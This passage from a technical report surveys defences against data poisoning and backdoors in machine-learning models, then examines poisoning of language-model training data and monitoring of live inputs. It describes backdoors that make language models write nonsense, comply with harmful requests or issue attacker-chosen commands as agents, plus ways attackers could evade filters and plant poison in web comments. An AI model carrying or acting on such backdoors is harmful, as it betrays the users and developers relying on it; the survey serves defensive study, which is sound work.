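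Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared shift is at least 6 times the variance divided by the poisoned fraction of the class. With a variance of 1, the guarantee requires a shift of about 11 when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 77 when 0.1% is. The shift of 6 in the example is too small for the guarantee, but the method can still work because the condition is stricter than necessary.

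Tests of the method on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. The main results cover eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each. The method removed every poisoned image in four of these attacks and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the share of marked images that got the attacker's label was within about one percentage point of the share for a model trained on clean data.

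The attack that left 57 images was also the least effective before the cleaning, with a 74% success rate. This makes sense, because a trigger that the model has learned less well has less effect on its representations. An attacker may have to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one, at least with this kind of poison.

The method also removes many clean examples. As written, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten classes to find 250 poisoned images in one of them. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are therefore clean, which is 7% of the clean data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but an average can hide losses in a rare group whose representations are unusual for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

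Researchers still use this approach. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models trained on computer code, where backdoors succeeded every time when 1% of the training data was poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the scores as part of a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model.

### Starting from a few verified examples

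Clean-label poison is harder for both methods to detect, probably because it does not come from another class. An attacker who adds a trigger only to photographs that already show dogs leaves no cat or horse features for a detector to find. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the share of triggered test images that still got the attacker's label after cleaning. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by making the estimates of the mean and variance less sensitive to outliers.

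| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE begins with a few training examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it used 20 clean examples, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. These are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE measures how similar every other example is to these 22. It compares their representations from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so the poison cannot influence the representations.

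An example's score is a weighted share of poison among the verified examples:

score = (sum of weights of the poisoned examples) / (sum of weights of all verified examples)

The weight of a verified example is exp(τ × similarity), where τ is a learned number that sets how much more weight closer matches get. SAGE removes an example if its score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 verified examples, two of which are poisoned, scores 2/22, or 0.09. If τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones scores 0.57, so SAGE removes it.

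Han and colleagues also tested three attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of them. It also removed 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean images and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attacks' success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

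Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped by as much as 5.1 percentage points in these tests. The filtering is probably not the main cause, because accuracy fell by just as much in the same experiment when an older method removed only about 200 of the 50,000 images.

Finding two poisoned examples to start from could be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisoned, someone who recognises every poisoned image would need to inspect about 200 to find two. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, a person would need to inspect at least 1,400 images to find two.

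Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who adapts to it. They acknowledge that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two verified ones would help less in finding the others. They expect this to weaken each image's contribution to the attack, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

### Comparing several signals

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another during training. Such examples usually need to have something in common, which may be visible in the corpus before training. TraceGuard therefore computes representations with publicly available encoders, without training the model it protects.

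It works on pairs of images and text. For each pair, it measures six features:

- how similar the text is to the texts of the nearest images
- how similar the image is to the images of the nearest texts
- whether moving from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same pairs as moving in the opposite order
- how far similarity falls when the same neighbours are compared in the other medium
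- how common the pair's most frequent short phrase is in the corpus
- how much better the text fits its neighbours if one phrase is deleted

For example, if captions of dogs, bridges and meals all contain the same brand name, the captions may resemble each other while the images don't. A single signal like this could easily have a harmless cause. TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many rank an image-caption pair in the top 10%.

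TraceGuard then calculates how many pairs to remove. For each candidate share p of the corpus, it takes the top p of one ranking and calculates the contrast c, the average count inside that group minus the average outside. It selects the p with the largest value of p × (c − 2), provided that c is at least 1. If the top 5% have an average count of 4, c is about 3.7 and the value is 0.084. If the top 10% average 2.5, the value is 0.022, so TraceGuard selects 5%. It may then adjust the selection by searching for phrases that the suspicious pairs share or for a sharp drop in a feature's values.

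Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against 19 attack configurations on models that match images with text, models that generate text about images, and image encoders reused for other tasks. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, though the clean losses ranged from none to 16%. In one test, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time after TraceGuard removed examples, but more than 87% of the time after the same number were removed at random.

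Removing most of the poison does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate after training was 94%, slightly higher than before. In a separate check, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. The small amount TraceGuard missed was therefore enough to sustain the attack. Evaluations need to report both the true-positive rate and the attack's success rate after retraining.

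TraceGuard had mixed results in tests against attackers who know the method. In one case, adapting the poison reduced TraceGuard's true-positive rate to 1%, but cut the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87% to 8%. In another, the true-positive rate fell to 13% and the attack's success rate after cleaning rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The first result supports the idea that hiding from TraceGuard weakens an attack, but the second shows that some attackers can hide and keep part of the attack's effect.

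In tests with one attack, TraceGuard also missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5%. If no cutoff gives enough contrast, it uses the smallest one tested, so it removes data even from a clean corpus. It discarded 5% to 10% of clean single-source corpora and 20% of a clean mixed-source corpus. For a team whose data is usually clean, that could be too much to lose from every new partition.

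### What the methods assume

| Method | What has to be true | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The poison forms one of the two main clusters in its class | Rare poison, subtle triggers, some clean-label attacks |
| Spectral signatures | The poison causes more variance than natural differences do, and the team can estimate its maximum amount | Rare poison, small shifts |
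| SAGE | The verified labels are right, and the verified poison resembles the rest | Varied poison, errors in the verified set |
| TraceGuard | The poison stands out in several rankings of a corpus with images and text | Rare poison, some adapted attacks |

Both older methods compare examples within a class, so they don't directly apply to web text, which has no class labels. They search every class because the team usually doesn't know which one the attacker chose. If the team knew, it would need to remove only 375 images in the CIFAR-10 example instead of 3,750. SAGE's two verified poisons came from the affected class, so in practice somebody must already have found signs of the attack there.

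As with drift tests, splitting the data by customer or source can make poison easier to detect if it is concentrated in one group.

Methods that rely on a set of clean examples can fail when very few of those examples are poisoned. Han and colleagues cite tests of five earlier methods of this kind, in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One method did worse than random guessing when a single image among 100 was poisoned. SAGE needs fewer verified examples, which makes it more practical to check them carefully, but its creators did not test what happens when one of them is poisoned.

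### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data, because otherwise it can't distinguish a trigger from any other feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model became more likely to classify other animals as cats when those animals wore hats. But cats in hats are plausible photographs with correct labels, so without such an assumption a detector has no more reason to flag them than to flag cats on sofas.

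A model can have a backdoor even when nobody has poisoned its training data. A model trained on the original ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph, and deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. Anyone who knows about such an association can exploit it.

The argument is convincing for a detector that uses only the training data, without information about how it was collected. It is weaker for mislabelled poison. A reviewer can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" has the wrong label, whether or not the sticky note on it counts as a natural feature. The argument also does not rule out using evidence from outside the data. If one new account supplied every image of a cat in a hat, the team has a reason to investigate even though the images are plausible. SAGE gets its outside evidence from an expert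 who has confirmed that two examples are poisoned.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also suggests that planted and natural backdoors can differ in practice. It searched clean models for patterns that act like triggers, then mixed inputs containing those patterns with ordinary images. Activation clustering could not distinguish the mixed sets from the clean ones, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues' point that a detector can miss a working trigger. But activation clustering found many planted backdoors in 2018, so some attacks leave traces that natural features do not.

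Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" calls a feature strong if adding one more training example that contains it changes the model a lot. To illustrate this, the paper puts a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, gives them all the same label, and trains 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Its detector uses an approximation that takes less compute, and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. The paper reports that the detector works against a range of standard attacks.

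If the backdoor isn't the strongest feature, the detector will flag something else. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the stronger feature would then make a better trigger, so there is no reason to flag the planted one instead. That is reasonable when looking for the model's weaknesses, but someone deciding what to delete still needs to distinguish planted features from natural ones. Removing every photograph with a tennis ball, for example, would also remove the examples from which the model learns what a tennis ball is.

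### What can be guaranteed

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an approximate limit on the damage that any attack could do, including attacks no one has tried yet. The paper considers a team that first deletes outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, and then trains a simple two-class classifier. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and can add poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction e of the clean ones.

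For any fixed model, the most damaging choice is to put all the poison at whichever point has the highest loss among those the filter allows. This gives an upper bound:

bound = average loss on clean data + e × highest loss the filter allows

If the average clean loss is 0.1, the highest allowed loss is 5 and e is 0.03, the bound is 0.25. The algorithm searches for the model with the lowest bound. It also produces a candidate attack, which shows how close the bound is to the damage an attacker could cause.

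The result holds only if the dataset is large enough for errors in training to resemble errors in use, and if deleting outliers doesn't change the clean data much. Under these assumptions, Steinhardt and colleagues certified that 30% poison could raise the error rate to at most 7% on a task with handwritten ones and sevens, and at most 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features that an attacker can use without creating outliers.

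The 7% and 10% limits also rely on a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which a real team does not know. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with at most 5% poison.

These guarantees cover the overall error rate, so they don't rule out a backdoor. Combining many models can give a guarantee for a single prediction. If a team splits the data into 100 parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the answer, a poisoned example can change only one vote. When 70 models vote for one answer and 30 for another, an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples to change the result. Withstanding 250 poisoned examples would take more than 500 models even if they all agreed, and each would train on less than 0.2% of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues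 note that a method of this general type, by Levine and Feizi, can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.

### Examining the finished model

A team that downloads a model often can't inspect its training data. Starting in 2020, TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, spent several years studying what can be learned from the model alone. Research teams submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. Finding the poisoned data itself was mostly outside the programme's scope.

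The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the team has similar models known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would produce the attacker's output. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

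Clean models caused many false alarms because they had learned shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass. This is close to what Khaddaj and colleagues would predict. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in one round, and those designed for images often failed on language. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

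Two tests examined weaker backdoors, which produce the attacker's output only some of the time. In the first, detectors built for question-answering models did almost as well on weaker backdoors as on strong ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In the second, which used language models, the top four detectors had perfect scores on strong backdoors, but some did much worse on weaker ones, with the worst close to random guessing. The second test included only 12 models with weaker backdoors, so it is better evidence that detectors can fail than of how often they do.

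The perfect scores also provide little evidence about today's largest systems. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the programme's gaps. They consider the detection methods computationally infeasible for very large language models, where a trigger could be an abstract idea or something earlier in a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

After detecting a backdoor, a team still has to decide what to do with the model. The programme tried further training, pruning and other repairs, which reduced the threat but could leave part of the backdoor behind. If the team has the training data, it can remove the suspected poison and retrain; otherwise, it has to accept some remaining risk or replace the model.

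A malicious supplier who controls training can cause a more fundamental problem than someone who only poisons the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows in theory that such a supplier can hide a backdoor that inspecting the finished model will not reveal.

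## Poison in the text used to train language models

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, so an attacker can try to poison a model without access to the company that builds it. An experiment from October 2025 suggests that this may take far less text than earlier research implied. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as a percentage of the training text. If an attack needed 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 documents, and a larger model would take more.

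### The 250-document study

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text for their size.

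They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, training a total of 72 models.

The researchers planted a harmless backdoor. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write nonsense after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

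The test compared the perplexity of a model's continuations of 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when the words in a text are less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the writing had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

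The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues got similar results in further experiments. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a model into an assistant, they planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000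 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The main experiment tested only three amounts of poison, so it does not quite support "near-constant." The results would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest needed 240. If the number needed grows as a power of the amount of training text, the fastest growth that fits the results is roughly the 0.3 power, which would give about 1,500 documents for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. That is six times as many as 250, but far fewer than the roughly 60 million that a fixed share of 0.1% would require.

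### Larger models, later training and worse behaviour

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study makes a seriously damaging attack on a leading commercial model more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents would be enough. It notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models and that writing nonsense is very different from stealing data.

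When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do before release.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive post-training, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. The poison was meant to make the finished model issue a command chosen by the attacker while working as an agent on somebody's computer. The behaviour survived post-training on clean data. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another.

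The researchers tried smaller amounts of poison only with the less effective trigger and a single random seed. For that seed, the success rate fell from 20% of prompts with 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The smaller amount was still ten times what the 2025 study used. The two experiments differ in several ways, but this suggests that a more complex behaviour can require much more poison. Even so, an attacker whose backdoor works on 1.4% of prompts might still reach many users.

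Every model in that experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so reducing the number of poisoned documents also reduced their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) varied number and share separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Only the number affected whether a backdoor worked. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

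Ordinary examples still had an effect, because they taught the model to misbehave only on inputs with the trigger. With too few of them, the model also misbehaves without the trigger, which testers can easily notice.

Another kind of attack on fine-tuning data gives the model a general liking for something, such as a country or a politician. Its success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000. One possible explanation for the difference from backdoor attacks is that ordinary examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to weaken the backdoor, but they may counteract a general preference.

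Later training can also weaken a general preference. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the chosen company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it shrank from 19 points to about 7.

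Larger models retained less of the poison's effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment but more of it in Hu and colleagues'. The largest model in either experiment had 4 billion parameters, so extrapolating either trend to a frontier model would be risky.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Comparing whole batches won't reveal the poison at this scale. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, they can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.00000025, as explained in the discussion of statistical tests. Developers therefore have to judge documents individually.

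Suppose a filter has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

poisoned documents flagged = 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

ordinary documents flagged = 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

precision = 248 / 1,000,248 ≈ 0.025%

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to review them all. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million. Checking documents at random would be even less productive, since a random sample of a million would contain an average of 0.25 poisoned ones.

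Low precision is much less of a problem if the developer deletes the flagged documents without reading them. A million documents is 0.1% of the collection, and ordinary filters had already removed more than 96% of Olmo 3's web text. Deleting the flagged documents would leave only two or three poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Automatic deletion can remove too much text about one subject, such as computer security, just as it can remove too much data from a rare group. It also gives the developer no information about who planted the poison or whether the same person has posted more.

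### How much poison a 99.9% filter lets through

An attacker who expects a filter can send more documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, calculate how many more. If an attack needs 250 documents to reach training, then:

documents needed before filtering = 250 / (1 − TPR)

They apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that poisoned documents average 1,150 tokens.

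| True-positive rate | Poisoned documents needed | Poisoned tokens | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.29 million | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. But the percentages make these filters look weaker than they are. By their own calculation, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many documents if a filter caught 99.9% of them.

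The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. It also uses a shorter average document than the 1,680 tokens they give. Using their figure would raise the last row to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%, without changing the number of documents. Banerjee and Aarne set the false-positive rate to zero, but acknowledge that a real filter would also remove a lot of harmless text and could make the model less capable.

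A more important assumption is that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who can run a similar filter could keep only the documents that pass it, and the real filter's true-positive rate on those might be close to zero. This is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the details of filters secret.

The assumption can also make the attacker's task look too easy. Hiding 250,000 related documents is harder than hiding 250, because documents in the larger set are more likely to share phrases or sources, and a developer who finds a few could use them to find the rest.

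### How existing filters perform

Real filters can fall far short of 99%. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) describe testing several in September 2026 on poison that makes a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other people's training examples. They mixed 100 poisoned instruction-response pairs with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset.

Three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) checked for unusual text in the instructions, the responses or both together. A fourth test used a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, safe and otherwise suitable for training. The table gives the true-positive rates.

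| Filter | Instructions only | Responses only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% |

In Furukawa and Oprea's results, five of the ten configurations detected no poisoned examples, although they write that most detected none. Several of the others were hardly better. Only 1.7% of the examples flagged by the language model were poisoned, compared with about 2% of all examples, so it did no better than picking at random.

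CVDD gave the best result when it examined only the responses. About 37% of the responses it flagged were poisoned, but it missed most of the poisoned ones. DATE found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of the instructions it flagged were poisoned. The researchers had removed duplicate text before running the detectors, and these percentages are consistent with DATE finding two of only five distinct poisoned instructions. If so, counting repeated instructions might have been more useful than looking for odd wording.

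The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the text because they knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned, which a real team wouldn't know. The base rate of poison was also about 80,000 times higher than in the example with a billion documents. On the other hand, the experiment covered one attack on one dataset. Anomaly detectors are designed to find text that looks unusual, and these poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics exercises, so the poor results are weak evidence of how the same detectors would do on cruder poison.

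Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which can remove poison that no filter has flagged. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims favouring a company survived. This is to be expected, because a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning and drops the meaningless parts. Rewriting would probably also have removed the nonsense documents in the 2025 study, but Souly and colleagues added them directly to the training data.

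Checking content works better when the poison consists of false statements that can be compared with a reliable source. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on medical misinformation and screened the models' outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. This kind of screen can flag unsupported medical claims, however well written.

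Screening outputs also avoids the base-rate problem in the training data, because the screen only has to recognise a false claim when the model makes one, rather than find a few bad pages among billions. But the method depends on how complete the graph is. A true finding too recent to be in the graph looks as unsupported as an invented one, and many subjects have no comparable database. Screening for false claims also cannot detect behaviour that involves none, such as revealing someone else's training data.

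### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In some cases, a person reading the training data would find nothing wrong with it at all. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they call subliminal learning. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls.
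2. The teacher generates unrelated data, such as strings of numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those strings.

The student then also tends to like owls, even though the numbers contain no reference to them. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues report that it almost disappeared when researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on data generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

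A plausible explanation is that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters slightly. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate the numbers the teacher generates then moves the student's parameters in a similar direction, so the student acquires the trait too. If the student starts with different parameters, training on the same numbers moves them in a direction that has no particular connection with the trait.

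If this is right, the trait must leave a statistical trace in the numbers, but the trace may be spread over thousands of records and affect only a model with a matching base. Neither a rule about forbidden words nor a person reading the records one by one would catch it. Knowing which model wrote the records would be more useful. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source model for every synthetic example and taking special care with data generated by the model being trained.

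Deliberate attacks of this kind require a shared base model, which would protect many developers, but a related attack by Draganov and colleagues appears to be less limited. It survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including some that were given full information about the attack.

In most of the researchers' tests, every example in the fine-tuning dataset was poisoned. A dishonest supplier could sell a developer such a dataset, but an outsider could poison only a far smaller share of a web crawl. Auditing the trained models sometimes revealed the planted preference, so the researchers recommend auditing models as well as checking the data. The audits were less successful when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

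### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Finding poisoned text online proves that somebody tried to poison a model, but showing that a deployed model was poisoned requires evidence that the text reached its training set and changed its behavior.

Banerjee and Aarne write that such an attack has already succeeded. According to their report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in 2025, was trained on it. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as established, but their source is a write-up by Pliny and a co-author.

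The claim that text in public repositories made it possible to bypass DeepSeek R1's restrictions is plausible, since developers train on public code. But even if the method works, that alone does not show that the repositories were the cause, because people regularly find prompts that get around a model's restrictions without having touched its training data. Trying the same prompts on a similar model trained before the text appeared online would help test the claim. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the text.

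The 2026 campaigns to spoil AI training data raise the same difficulty. People who publish corrupted pages for crawlers to collect have clearly attempted poisoning, but the number of pages published, or even downloaded by crawlers, does not show how many survive filtering or whether any model became worse.

There is better evidence that text on the web can change a model by accident. Anthropic traced odd behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4 to fictional transcripts it had published, which were not designed as poison.

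Graf and colleagues estimated how often poison would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To simulate this, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced comments with poison and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's data.

They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The inserted text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

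0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters removed most of the pages, but apparently for reasons mostly unrelated to the poison.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. This estimate is probably too low for real websites, because the simulation did not include spam protection or moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than those for Olmo 3.

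Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's training data, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share. A poison filter with a 99.9% true-positive rate would raise the number of comments needed for 250 poisoned pages from about 6,500 to more than six million, provided the attacker could not learn to evade the filter.

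## Monitoring live inputs, retraining data and retrieval stores

A team can hold back a suspicious training partition overnight while somebody investigates, but a live request usually needs an answer within a second. Labels for live inputs arrive late, if at all. A bad input can harm the model's immediate output, and can also harm the next model if the team later retrains on it.

The model also influences which correct answers come back. ACM Queue's research-summary column, *The Morning Paper*, gives the example of a system that scores 100 videos but shows a user only the top 10. The other 90 get no clicks, even if the user would have liked them, and a model retrained on the click data may learn that they were unpopular.

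### Comparing served features with recomputed ones

Many systems calculate each feature in two places. One program prepares old records for training and another prepares live requests. If the programs differ, the result is training-serving skew. Google's serving systems log a sample of live requests and send it back to the training pipeline, where the validator from *Data Validation for Machine Learning* matches it with the training data, record by record. A comparison of this kind has four steps:

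1. When the model answers a request, log an identifier, the time and the exact feature values the model received.
2. Later, run the training code on the same requests.
3. Match the two sets of records by identifier.
4. For each feature, calculate the share of matched records whose two values differ by more than a small tolerance.

Suppose the taxi model uses the expected duration of a trip, which the training code calculates in seconds. After an engineer updates the serving code, it returns the duration in milliseconds.

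| Ride | Served value | Recomputed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 600,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 102 | 1,260,000 | 1,260 | 1,000 |
| 103 | 420 | 420 | 1 |
| 104 | 900,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

A constant ratio of 1,000 suggests a change of units. Ride 103 went through a server that still ran the old code, so grouping the mismatches by software version would lead the engineer to the update.

Summary statistics would catch this fault too. Even if only 1% of requests went through the new code, the average duration would rise about elevenfold. Matching records is more useful when the wrong values look ordinary. Suppose that for one request in 1,000, a bug makes the serving code read some other rider's average tip. The distribution of tips stays the same, so no test on that column will detect the bug. The chance that n matched records include at least one bad one is:

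1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 3,000 records, this is 95%. A KS test would need millions of records, even if the wrong values were extreme. Matching needs so few because it compares each served value with its own correct value, so ordinary variation between rides doesn't matter.

The method finds only differences between the two programs. If the maps service itself switches to milliseconds, both columns contain 600,000 and the ratio is 1. The method also misses a poisoned record, because its values are the same in both columns.

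A test on held-out records can't reveal a serving bug if it runs only the training code. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a drill with a bug planted in a new model's serving code. The model passed its held-out test with an AUC of 1, but that result is meaningless because the drill derived the test labels from the model's own scores. A shadow comparison, which runs a new model on incoming requests without using its answers, then found an average difference in scores of 0.61, far above the limit of 0.05. The drill used synthetic data and only one planted bug, so it illustrates the check but doesn't measure how often the check works.

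### Data that arrives late

Recomputed values can also differ from served ones because more data has arrived since. According to *USDB* (2026), engineers at ByteDance frequently see recommendation models improve in offline training and then do worse in live tests. A major cause is that the list of a user's recent actions differs between training and serving.

Suppose a user watches videos at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10, but a network delay keeps the 10:05 record from reaching the server until 10:20. A model that makes a recommendation at 10:12 has records of only two videos. If the training code later collects everything the user watched before 10:12, it finds three, and the new model learns from information that it won't have when it makes live recommendations.

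The usual approach is to save a complete snapshot of the model's input at each request, which takes a lot of storage when histories are long. ByteDance saves only the most recent actions and some timestamps, then rebuilds the rest from its archive. Timestamps alone could restore actions that were not in the original input, so the system also tracks which version of the history the model used.

Two other common remedies are to use the same code for training and serving, and to look up each past feature value as it stood at the time of the request. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that neither measures how stale the served values are. Training and serving may both record zero trips in the past hour for a rider because the data for the latest trip hasn't arrived yet. Logging the age of each value when the model reads it would show that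 the count was stale.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

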